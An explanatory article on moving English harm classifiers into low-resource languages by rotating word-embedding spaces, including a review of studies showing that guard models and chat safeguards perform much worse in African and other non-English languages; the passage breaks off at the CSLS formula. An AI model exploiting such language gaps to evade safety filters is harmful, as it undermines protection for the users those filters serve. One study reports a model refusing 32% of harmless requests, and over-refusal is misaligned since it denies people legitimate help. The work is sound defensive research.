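# Moving Harmful-Content Classifiers into Low-Resource Languages by Aligning Embedding Spaces

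## The proposal: an English harm filter applied to another language's vectors

A harm classifier is a model that scores text for harmful content, such as hate speech or a request for help making a weapon. Placed before or after an AI system, it can serve as a safety filter that blocks or flags any text scoring above a threshold. Developers usually build harm classifiers by having people label thousands of texts as harmful or harmless, then training a model to reproduce those labels. English has many such labelled datasets, but most languages have few or none, and safety filters tend to be weaker in them.

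One proposed remedy is to reuse the English classifier. Language software turns words into lists of numbers, called vectors, and the vectors for different languages are arranged in roughly similar ways. If a researcher can rotate another language's vectors onto the English ones, the English classifier might work on them unchanged, even though nobody has labelled any harmful text in that language.

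Researchers call the languages that would benefit "low-resource", a term with no agreed definition. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of work on Nigerian languages, puts over 90% of the world's 7,170 languages in this class. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term and found that it could mean a lack of money or political standing, of speakers and experts, of data and tools, or of a community's say over what gets built. A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource, as Quechua is with its millions. Languages can also leave the class, and *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) gives Arabic as an example. For a harm filter, the useful definition is a language with little digital text and few datasets or tools, however many people speak it. The proposal gets around the lack of labels but still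 needs a good deal of raw text.

### Word vectors and their axes

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word, sentence or prompt, with similar meanings getting nearby vectors. Word embeddings rely on the idea that words with similar meanings appear near the same words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this with crude vectors made by counting how often a word appears near "computer", "data" and "pie" in Wikipedia. The counts are 3,325, 3,982 and 5 for "information"; 1,670, 1,683 and 5 for "digital"; and 2, 8 and 442 for "cherry".

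The cosine measures how closely two vectors match in direction. It is their dot product, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, "information" and "digital" score 0.996, while "information" and "cherry" score 0.018.

Practical systems learn shorter vectors, of some 50 to 1,000 numbers, instead of storing counts. The program word2vec gives every word a random vector and then works through a large body of text. At each word, it adjusts the vectors so that the word's dot product with its actual neighbours rises and its dot product with randomly drawn words falls. After training, words that appear near similar words have similar vectors, though no single number has a clear meaning. A later program, fastText, also learns vectors for fragments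 of words, which helps in languages where a noun or verb has many rare forms. Its developers offer ready-made vectors for 157 languages.

A monolingual embedding space consists of the vectors learned from text in one language. Its axes are arbitrary because this kind of training depends only on the dot products between vectors, which stay the same if every vector is rotated in the same way. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, state more generally that any rotation or reflection of the space gives an identical loss, the error score that training tries to lower. The orientation therefore depends on chance, mostly in the random starting vectors. Even two runs on exactly the same text can give words the same neighbours at different coordinates, according to *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014).

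Historians of language met this problem early, because they wanted to compare a word's vectors from different periods. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016) used a rotation to bring the periods onto common axes, and *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026) did the same for centuries of Sinhala. The problem is harder for English and Amharic, because the words differ as well as the axes.

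### Moving the classifier

The simplest harm classifier is linear. It computes a score

z = w·x + b

where x is the vector of the text, w a list of weights learned from the labelled examples, and b a constant. In logistic regression, the version that Jurafsky and Martin teach, the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then turns the score into a probability, and the usual cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0. The weights pick out a direction in the space, the harm direction. The further a text's vector lies along it, the higher the score.

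A two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong when the axes differ. Suppose the English classifier has w = (3, 1) and b = −1, and flags anything that scores above zero. An English threat at (0.9, 0.2) scores 2.7 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.9, so the filter flags it. Suppose a second language's space has the same shape but is rotated by a quarter-turn. The translated threat is then at (−0.2, 0.9) and scores −0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = −0.7, so the filter misses it, even though its neighbours are the same as in English. Rotating the second space back by a quarter-turn restores the score to 1.9.

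An engineer first trains word vectors with several hundred dimensions on raw text in the target language, then fits a matrix that maps those vectors into the English space. The matrix is fitted using anchors, which are matched pairs such as a word and its translation. In *A Survey of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models* (2017), Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard describe training the vectors separately and then mapping them as the most popular way to build a shared space. If the map may only rotate or reflect the vectors, the fitting problem is called orthogonal Procrustes, and a computer can quickly find its exact solution.

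The software looks up the vector for each word in a new text, applies the map, and combines the results into the English classifier's input format. The classifier must have been trained on the same English vectors that the map targets, combined in the same way, so a classifier built on a different encoder cannot be used.

Averaging the word vectors is the way to combine them that takes the least computation. With a linear classifier, the score of the average is the average of the scores the words would get individually, so each word has a fixed harm score wherever it appears. An engineer can read these scores to see why the filter flagged a text. But averaging discards word order, so "Soldiers protect villagers from rebels" gets the same score as "Rebels protect villagers from soldiers."

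The alternative is to feed the mapped vectors in order into a neural network. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment of Contextual Word Embeddings, with Applications to Zero-shot Dependency Parsing*, Schuster, Ram and colleagues (2019) did this for parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Each word's vector varied with the sentence around it, so where they had a dictionary, they fitted the map on each word's average vector and then applied it to every occurrence of the word. The parser shared its parameters across languages, and on six test languages it beat the previous best transfer method by 6.8 points on average. This is good evidence that a network can work on vectors mapped from a language it never trained on, although parsing has little to do with recognising a threat.

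*Neural Cross-Lingual Relation Extraction Based on Bilingual Word Embedding Mapping* (2019) used the same pipeline for relation extraction because it needs only a small dictionary and no translated sentences. Maystre and colleagues tested the classifier step on embeddings from a recommender system rather than from two languages. They trained classifiers for 19 film genres on one version of the embeddings, then ran them on versions from later retrainings. The classifiers worked better when a rotation aligned the versions than when an unrestricted linear map did. But the versions covered the same films and drew on overlapping months of ratings, so they were much more alike than the embeddings of two languages are.

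### Four meanings of "without labelled data"

Zero-shot transfer means using a classifier in a language for which it had no labelled training examples. Robnik-Šikonja, Reba and Mozetič (2020) use the term this way in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Sentiment Classifiers*, where they moved models among 13 languages to sort tweets by positive or negative feeling. The phrase "without labelled data" doesn't specify what other resources the engineer has, and those resources determine which methods are possible.

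The most common situation, and a fairly manageable one, is to have a bilingual dictionary but no harm labels. *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning* (Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues, 2020) reports that PanLex, a project to collect word lists for every language, had at least 20 entries for 6,854 language varieties, at least 200 for 2,364 and at least 2,000 for 369. Some methods had already worked from as few as 25 word pairs.

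Another language may have no harm labels but have parallel sentences, the same text in both languages. Artetxe and colleagues count 343 languages in one such collection, with around 100,000 sentences per language pair on average, and 837 language varieties in a corpus of Bible translations. Parallel sentences show words in context, so they can train a model that embeds whole sentences. However, Bible translations probably contain little of the vocabulary of online abuse.

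The strictest reading allows no cross-lingual signal, only raw text in each language. Artetxe and colleagues doubt that this situation arises in practice. A language with plenty of raw text nearly always has some translations as well, and raw text is itself scarce. In November 2019, nearly half of Wikipedia's 307 language editions had fewer than 10,000 articles. They also point out that many methods described as unsupervised rely on a shared script or on identically spelled words. Their argument seems right for harm filters. An engineer who has even a short word list should use it, and is more likely to lack enough text to train the vectors than to lack such a list.

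Finally, there may be no labels even for testing, in which case nobody can measure whether the filter works. Every published score for zero-shot transfer comes from a language with a labeled test set, so the tested languages are better off in this respect than the ones the method is meant for. Existing labels can also be poor. Robnik-Šikonja and colleagues dropped Albanian and Spanish from their study because the annotators agreed too little with one another, and even with themselves.

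The ways of moving a classifier differ in what ties the two languages together:

| Method | What it needs to connect the languages |
|---|---|
| Rotation from a word list | A bilingual dictionary, possibly very small |
| Map without a word list | Raw text in both languages; in practice often shared spellings too |
| Sentence encoder trained on translations | Parallel sentences |
| Multilingual encoder trained on mixed raw text | Enough text in each language during the encoder's training; no translations |
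| English probe (a small classifier on a language model's internal vectors) | Exposure to both languages in the model's training; matched prompts if a map is added |
| Machine translation into English | Usually parallel sentences, though systems trained on raw text alone exist |

These methods can all score text without harm labels in the target language, but evaluating the scores requires some of those labels.

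### Measuring a filter

Suppose a test set has four harmful texts and six harmless ones. The classifier scores the harmful texts 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the harmless ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The threshold is 0.5.

The filter catches three of the four harmful texts, so its recall is 0.75. It also flags one of the six harmless texts, a false-alarm rate of 17%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, which here is three out of four, or 0.75. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is also 0.75.

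AUROC does not depend on the threshold. *Classification*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, defines it as the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gives 1. The ten texts form 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. The harmful text scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875.

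If the move to another language halves every score, the ranking doesn't change and the AUROC is still 0.875. But the highest score is now 0.45, which is below the English threshold, so the filter catches nothing. A good AUROC after transfer therefore means that some useful threshold may exist, though not necessarily the English one.

A different weakness of F1 is that it depends on how common harmful texts are in the test set. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, but only 100 harmful texts out of 10,000, the filter would catch 75 harmful texts and raise 1,650 false alarms, and F1 would fall from 0.75 to about 0.08. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because a filter that never flagged anything would be right on 99% of those texts.

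### What has to hold

One of the proposal's three conditions is that the spaces match. Distances among the words of one language must be nearly the same as distances among their translations, or no rotation can align the two sets. Researchers call this the isomorphism assumption. Maystre and colleagues proved that if the dot products within two sets of matched vectors nearly agree, some rotation or reflection brings the sets close together. Whether they nearly agree for a given pair of languages has to be measured. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) adds that both spaces must have the same number of dimensions and that the engineer must be able to supply matched pairs or induce them from the data.

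The map also has to preserve the harm direction. A map can fit thousands of words well on average and still fit poorly along the one direction the filter uses. A seed dictionary of family members, animals and household objects gives little evidence about where to map slurs and threats. Closeness in meaning doesn't guarantee that two words are equally harmful, since near-synonyms can differ in tone. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, contrast "fake" and "forgery" with "copy" and "reproduction".

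The filter also works only if harm means the same thing in both languages. The weights in w reflect what the people who labelled the English texts found harmful. Another language may have a slur with no English counterpart, or an everyday word whose nearest English neighbour is an insult. Better alignment can't fix this, because the labels can be wrong even when the vectors line up perfectly, and only someone who knows the language would notice.

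## How much weaker AI safety filters are in low-resource languages

Moving an English classifier into another language is worthwhile only if existing filters do badly there. Published results often fail to separate two kinds of failure. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run a separate filter, now often a guard model (a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe). A refusal failure means the chat model helped with something it should have declined. A filter failure means the filter passed a harmful text or blocked a harmless one. An aligned classifier would replace the filter, not the chat model, so only filter failures are directly relevant to whether one is worth building.

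### Guard models and African policies

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on conversations set in African countries. The test started from questions that 155 experts, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written to draw bad answers out of AI systems. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules on how an assistant in that country should respond. Other language models then wrote two short conversations, one in which the assistant followed the rules and one in which it broke them. The filters had to tell the two apart. In a Nigerian example, the rules forbid presenting a pastor's work as a route to wealth, and the assistant breaks them by suggesting that a new ministry could be lucrative.

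The team used Google Translate to translate the policies and conversations into Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. They discarded any pair if either part scored below 70 out of 100 on an automatic measure of translation quality, a cut-off they set with help from four native speakers. They also dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, whose conversations averaged 0.38. That left 2,307 test items, including 435 in Swahili but only 39 in Nyanja.

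Each model was tested under three conditions: everything in English, an English policy with an African-language conversation, and everything in the African language. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for all eight guard models and three of the seven general-purpose models.

| Model | Type | All English | English policy, African conversation | All African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Guard, applies a supplied policy | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 |
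| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Guard, applies a supplied policy | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Guard, applies a supplied policy | 82.06 | 67.79 | 75.37 |
| CultureGuard 8B | Guard, fixed categories | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Guard, fixed categories | 63.70 | 30.32 | 41.84 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Guard, fixed categories | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard, fixed categories | 50.22 | 44.50 | 37.61 |
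| NeMoGuard 8B | Guard, fixed categories | 36.94 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| Qwen 32B | General-purpose | 98.56 | 80.87 | 73.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General-purpose | 98.51 | 87.62 | 76.50 |
| DeepSeek 671B | General-purpose | 98.42 | 83.14 | 80.59 |

A general-purpose model had the best English score, 98.56, but its score fell to 73.31 when everything was in an African language. The best guard model's score fell from 97.26 to 78.27. These drops are larger than they look, because a filter that flagged every conversation would score about 67 if half the conversations contain a violation, as the design implies.

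The middle condition applies English standards to text in another language, which is closest to what an aligned classifier would do. The best guard model lost about 12 points in this condition. When the policy was also translated, the 120B model lost another 30 points, probably because it had to interpret rules in a language it handles poorly. A linear classifier wouldn't have this problem because it has fixed weights and no policy to interpret.

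UbuntuGuard is also an imperfect guide to harm filters because much of it concerns whether advice follows local rules, which guard models with fixed categories aren't built to apply. Their low scores, even in English, partly reflect that mismatch. The ranking of languages is uncertain too. With everything translated, the error rate was 24% for Swahili, 32% for Zulu, 42% for Luganda and 44% for Nyanja, but the Luganda figure is based on 74 conversations and the Nyanja figure on 39.

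### Sorting harmful prompts from harmless ones

In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to ordinary filtering, deciding whether a single prompt is safe. The prompts are in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, with English versions of each. For each language, the language model Grok 3 wrote roughly 500 scenarios set in countries where people speak it, with two harmless and two harmful prompts per scenario. In a scenario about fake charity appeals for refugees in Goma, a harmless prompt asks how to register a charity there, and a harmful one asks for help with the fraud. Three native speakers labelled every prompt, and annotators corrected the machine translations.

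The score is weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts, weighted by how common each kind is. Since the two kinds are about equally common here, random guessing would score around 50. Nearly half the guard models scored 53.1 or less in the African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the other guard models mostly flagged harmless ones.

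Commercial general-purpose models did far better, and so did AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model with extra training on African languages, which reached 90.6. So the prompts can be classified well. Most guard models seem to have had too little exposure to the languages, and word vectors trained on little text could have the same weakness.

The team then trained much smaller filters by fine-tuning AfroXLMR, an encoder (a model that turns text into vectors instead of writing replies) with 270 million parameters, on labelled prompts in all ten languages and English. The fine-tuned model performed about as well as ShieldGemma 9B, a guard model more than 30 times its size, which is encouraging for anyone who has to run a filter on cheap hardware. But ShieldGemma averaged only 53.1 in the African languages, so matching it is not a strong result. The small model also learned from labels in the target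 languages, which an aligned classifier would not have, and those labels were produced by the same process as the test prompts.

A third test suggests that the amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain how well filters work in it. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran five open filters on hate-speech test cases in eleven languages, none of them especially short of text. They measured how well each filter ranked hateful statements without slurs or profanity above harmless texts that resemble hate, such as replies quoting an insult to condemn it. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.84 in English but 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters, barely above chance. It missed 9% of the English hate, 63% of the Arabic and 77% of the Hindi.

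A bigger model did not close this gap. Increasing the model's size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the English AUROC from 0.73 to 0.84 but left the Hindi figure at 0.54. PolyGuard also scored 0.54 on Hindi and 0.59 on Arabic, although its training covered both languages. The guard models were built to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech, and two of the three researchers work for a company that sells moderation tools. Even so, a filter with an AUROC near 0.5 would not work well at any threshold.

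For many languages, nobody can measure the gap. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a guard model for eight Southeast Asian languages, left out Khmer and Lao because no benchmark existed for them.

### When chat models fail to refuse

Refusals are harder to measure than filter decisions because a model can fail to help just by producing nonsense. Azime and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade chat models' answers to the AfriGuard prompts, with a separate category for answers that were harmless only because they were incoherent, irrelevant or in the wrong language. They found many such answers in the African languages. In those languages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 out of 100 for handling risk, compared with 76.0 in English, and 8.4 for language quality, compared with 74.1. GPT-5.6 Luna's risk score was nearly the same as in English, at 96.7 compared with 98.8. Human reviewers in Amharic, Swahili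 and Yoruba agreed with 87% to 96% of the grader's labels.

A test that counts only harmful answers would treat nonsensical ones as safe. Refusal detectors can also introduce errors. An existing multilingual detector scored below 70 F1 on AfriGuard answers, while one the team trained on African languages scored above 90.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) ran into the same problem with requests for copyrighted song lyrics. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced English lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so its failure could be mistaken for caution. On 75 requests that the model could attempt in every language tested, it gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If the true English rate were also 9.3%, 75 safe answers in a row would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The gap is probably real for this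 model, though no Yoruba speaker checked the machine-made Yoruba labels.

Other models are least safe in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 closed chat models, most of them at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million responses in all. English was the least safe language for 22 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, but GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

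To separate the possible causes, the team used item response theory, which test designers use to tell a pupil's ability apart from a question's difficulty. Here the pupil is a chat model, and a safe answer counts as a correct one:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is the logistic function. θ is the model's general robustness, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, and τ is any further difficulty specific to this prompt in that language. α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

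Suppose α = 1, θ = 1.5 and β = 0.5. The chance of a safe answer in English is σ(1), or 73%. If δ = 0, γ = 0.2 and τ = 1.3 in Swahili, the chance falls to σ(−0.5), or 38%, mostly because of the prompt rather than the language. To separate the estimates of γ and τ, the team held τ close to zero for the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages. For the rest, they used a penalty that shrinks τ unless the data clearly support a large value.

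Some of the largest values of τ came from bad translations. In Bengali, for example, a question about hot-wiring a car became a question about warming up a car. But overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether Grok only seemed safer in low-resource languages because it had failed to understand the prompts. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, labelled Grok's responses as genuine or as signs of incomprehension, and found incomprehension in 2.2% of the Javanese, Swahili and Bengali responses combined. Removing those cases raised the Javanese rate of unsafe answers from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the English rate, so obvious incomprehension does not explain the difference. But the check counted any refusal or engagement with the content as genuine, so it would miss vague answers from a model that only partly understood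 the request. AfriGuard's categories are stricter about this.

The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts, with eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than the first set. English does seem to be the weaker language for a fair share of chat models, but which models those are depends on the prompts.

Open models are just as uneven. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated 200 harmful requests into dozens of languages and counted unsafe answers. Olmo 3.1 32B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% in English to an average of 13.7% in translation, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. GPT-OSS-20B stayed below 1% throughout, but it refused 32% of the matched harmless requests. That figure may be too high, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Qwen3.5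 27B refused 3.5% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of the harmful ones in English and 0.4% in translation, so a better filter would have had very few unsafe answers left to block in this test.

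## Fitting a rotation between two embedding spaces from a word list

To run an English harm classifier on Yoruba text, an engineer starts with word vectors for each language and a list of translated words, called anchors. *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax* (Smith, Turban and colleagues, 2017) compares aligning the vectors to laying one map of England, drawn without a compass, over another and turning it until the big cities line up. The anchors correspond to the cities.

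### From an unrestricted map to a rotation

The idea goes back to Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, who plotted the vectors for a few numbers and animals in English and Spanish and saw much the same arrangement in both. They took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language, got translations from Google Translate, and looked for a matrix W that would bring each word's vector x as close as possible to its translation's vector y:

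minimise Σ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

The double bars stand for length, and the sum runs over the anchors. To test W, they mapped the next 1,000 words and looked up each one's nearest neighbour in the other language, a test called bilingual lexicon induction. The nearest neighbour was the right translation for 33% of words from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. With several billion words of raw text, the Spanish figure rose to 53%.

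The formula allows W to stretch or skew the space. *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2015) requires W to be orthogonal, so it can only rotate or reflect the space. This corrects a mismatch in the earlier method, which fitted W by straight-line distance but looked words up by cosine. The two measures agree if every vector has length 1 and W is orthogonal. In the paper's English–Spanish test with 300-dimensional vectors, accuracy rose from 30% to 39%.

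Xing and colleagues fitted W in small steps, replacing it with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each one. The steps were unnecessary because this is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, for which Peter Schönemann had published an exact solution in 1966. Maystre and colleagues set out that solution in two lines. Smith and colleagues used it for word vectors, as did Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2016) in *Learning principled bilingual mappings of word embeddings while preserving monolingual invariance*.

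Smith and colleagues also argue that the map W has to be orthogonal. For the similarity between two words to be the same whichever language is mapped into the other, the map back must be Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped. A word mapped into the other language and back should end up where it started, so WᵀW must leave every vector unchanged, which makes W orthogonal. This is a good reason to want a rotation, but it doesn't show that a rotation relates the vectors of two real languages.

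### The solution, step by step

Let X hold the other language's anchor vectors as columns, and let Y hold the English ones in the same order. The squared distance to minimise expands into three parts:

‖WX − Y‖² = Σ‖Wxᵢ‖² + Σ‖yᵢ‖² − 2 Σ yᵢ·Wxᵢ

An orthogonal W doesn't change lengths, so the first sum equals Σ‖xᵢ‖². The first two parts are therefore the same for every W we might choose, and the distance is smallest when Σ yᵢ·Wxᵢ is largest. That sum is the trace (the total of the diagonal entries) of YᵀWX. Moving the first factor of a product to the end doesn't change its trace, so the quantity to maximise is

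tr(WXYᵀ)

The next step uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation or reflection. For the matrix YXᵀ it gives

YXᵀ = USVᵀ

where U and V are orthogonal and S has the stretch factors σ₁, σ₂ and so on along its diagonal, none of them negative. Then XYᵀ = VSUᵀ, and the trace becomes

tr(WVSUᵀ) = tr(SZ) = σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …, with Z = UᵀWV

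Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix is greater than 1. The total is therefore largest when all the diagonal entries of Z are 1, which makes Z the identity matrix. Solving UᵀWV = I for W gives

W = UVᵀ

With 300-dimensional vectors, the computer only has to decompose one 300 × 300 matrix, however many anchors there are.

If one of the stretch factors is zero, the matching entry of Z does not affect the total, and the best W is no longer unique. This always happens when there are fewer anchors than dimensions. With 25 word pairs and 300 dimensions, the anchors don't determine how W maps at least 275 directions. Methods that start from so few pairs address this by using the first rough map to find additional likely pairs, then fitting again.

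### An example in two dimensions

Let the English vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let their translations be (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This is the same quarter-turn that made the English filter miss a threat in the earlier example. Writing each matrix row by row, Y is the identity matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and X is [[0, −1], [1, 0]], so

YXᵀ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]

This matrix is already orthogonal, with both stretch factors equal to 1, so W = UVᵀ is the same matrix, [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]. It sends (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0, 1), as it should. It also sends the translated threat at (−0.2, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.2), where the English filter flags it, even though the threat wasn't one of the anchors.

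Now suppose that the second translation is at (−0.8, 0.6), perhaps because the dictionary entry is slightly wrong. The two translations are 53° apart and the English words are 90° apart, so no rotation can match both pairs. The calculation gives

YXᵀ = [[0, 1], [−0.8, 0.6]]

with stretch factors of 1.26 and 0.63, and

W = [[0.32, 0.95], [−0.95, 0.32]]

This W rotates the space by 72°, halfway between the 90° that would align one pair and the 53° that would align the other. Each mapped translation therefore lands 18° from its English word.

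Without the restriction, W = [[0.75, 1], [−1.25, 0]] fits both pairs perfectly. But if the quarter-turn was right and the new pair was a mistake, this map sends a word at (−1, 0) to (−0.75, 1.25), which is 31° off and 46% too long. The fitted rotation is 18° off and keeps the length. The unrestricted map is still exact for words in line with the good anchor, but its squared error averaged over all directions is three times that of the rotation.

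### Least squares and canonical correlation

If the map isn't restricted to a rotation, the fit is ordinary least squares. Another alternative, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), transforms the vectors of both languages. It first whitens each set, rescaling the vectors so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated, and then rotates the whitened sets onto each other.

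In 2016, Artetxe and colleagues compared these maps on English and Italian with 5,000 anchors and 1,500 test words. They also used analogy questions, such as "big is to biggest as small is to what?", to check whether each map damaged the English vectors.

| Map | Right translation found | English analogies solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.66% |
| Least squares | 34.93% | 73.80% |
| Least squares, vectors normalised and centred | 38.47% | 73.71% |
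| CCA | 37.80% | 69.64% |
| Rotation | 36.73% | 76.66% |
| Rotation, vectors normalised | 36.87% | 76.66% |
| Rotation, vectors normalised and centred | 39.27% | 76.59% |

A rotation preserves every dot product, so it can't reduce accuracy on the analogies. The tiny drop in the last row comes from the centring. On translation, once the vectors are normalised and centred, the rotation beats least squares by only 0.8 points, or 12 words out of 1,500.

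The rotation's advantage over an unrestricted map grows when there are few anchor pairs relative to the number of dimensions. An unrestricted map between 300-dimensional spaces has 90,000 free parameters, about twice as many as a rotation, and it can fit any 300 independent pairs perfectly, even if the "translations" are random. When Xing and colleagues increased the dimensions from 300 to 700 with the same 6,000 word pairs, the accuracy of the unrestricted least-squares map fell from 30% to 21%, while the rotation's rose from 39% to 41%. Part of the difference may come from length normalisation, which they applied only with the rotation.

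Bad anchors do even more damage. Smith and colleagues replaced their English–Italian dictionary with the 47,074 strings spelled the same in both vocabularies, such as "DNA". The accuracy of least squares fell from 34% to 1% and that of CCA from 36% to 29%, while their own rotation-based method fell only from 43% to 40%. The comparison favors the rotation a little, because their method also used a better way of looking words up. But CCA used the same plain lookup as least squares and lost only 7 points, so the lookup can't explain why least squares collapsed. A more likely explanation is that wrong pairs can make least squares shrink and distort the space, whereas they can only make a rotation turn it the wrong way.

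CCA has a different weakness, which is that whitening amplifies the directions in which words vary least, and those variances are usually estimated from the dictionary words alone. If there are no more anchors than dimensions, CCA will find a perfect correlation between any two sets of vectors. *Generalizing and Improving Bilingual Word Embedding Mappings with a Multi-Step Framework* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) showed that all three methods contain the same rotation and differ only in what they do before and after it. Across four language pairs, whitening without undoing it afterwards, as CCA does, lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points.

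In the same experiments, a plain rotation was 2 to 5 points less accurate at finding translations than a method that whitens both languages' vectors, rotates them, gives more weight to the directions that match best and then undoes the whitening. Using this method for a harm filter would change the English vectors too, so the engineer would have to retrain the classifier on the new ones. That is feasible because the English labels exist, but it means the engineer can't simply reuse an existing classifier.

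### Preparing the vectors and the word list

Word vectors differ in length, and longer vectors have more weight in the sum of squared distances. Scaling every vector to length 1 weights all anchors equally. It also makes the squared distance between a mapped word and its translation equal to 2 − 2cos(Wx, y), so minimising the sum of squared distances maximises the sum of the cosines.

Centring means subtracting a language's average vector from all its vectors. A rotation keeps the origin fixed and can't move all the vectors by the same amount in one direction, so centring does this first. Artetxe and colleagues (2016) also centre the vectors because two words picked at random shouldn't be similar on average, and centring removes any similarity that all words share. In their results, centring improved translation more than switching to a rotation did.

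However, centring the vectors changes their lengths, and rescaling them moves their average away from zero again. *Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?* (2019) therefore proposes repeating the two steps until both conditions hold. Xu and Koehn (2021), in *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Dependency Parsing through Contextual Embedding Transformation*, found five rounds sufficient. Their vectors vary with the sentence around a word, and such vectors crowd into a narrow cone. The width of the cone differed between languages, and a rotation can't fit a narrow cone to a wide one because it preserves angles. Repeating the two steps spread the vectors out in every language, and an English-trained parser then labelled an average of 1.4 percentage points more words correctly across six other languages.

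Xu and Koehn trained their English parser on vectors that had already gone through these steps. If developers instead trained a harm classifier on raw English vectors, the engineer has to retrain it on processed vectors or reverse the English steps after mapping.

Frequent words make the best anchors for the word list. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) point out in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* that rare words get fewer updates during training, so their vectors are less reliable. Smith and colleagues found the right Italian word for 69% of test words among the 5,000 most common in English, but for only 20% of those ranked between 100,000 and 200,000. More raw text helps. When translating moderately rare words, ranked 15,000 to 19,000, into Spanish, Mikolov and colleagues had the right answer among the top five about 60% of the time with billions of words of text and 25% of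 the time with much smaller collections. Many slurs and threats are probably rare in the encyclopedias and news sites that supply most text in low-resource languages, so the words a harm filter needs most may have some of the least reliable vectors.

Translated sentences can also serve as anchors. Smith and colleagues added up the word vectors in each of 500,000 sentences from the European Parliament, scaled the sums to length 1 and fitted the rotation on those. It translated single words about as well as the rotation fitted on the dictionary. In a second test, which was to pick out the Italian translation of an English sentence from 200,000 candidates, a rotation fitted on 300,000 sentence pairs succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 55% for the dictionary rotation. The fitting and test sentences came from the same parliament, which favors the sentence rotation. But a filter that averages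 word vectors works on much the same kind of sums, so fitting on parallel text is probably worth trying where it is available.

### Hub words and the CSLS correction

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, some vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of a great many others, while some vectors are the nearest neighbour of none. *Loss in Translation* (2018) notes that hubs remain after an orthogonal fit. They displace correct translations in nearest-neighbour lookups.

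Conneau and colleagues correct for this with a score called cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS:

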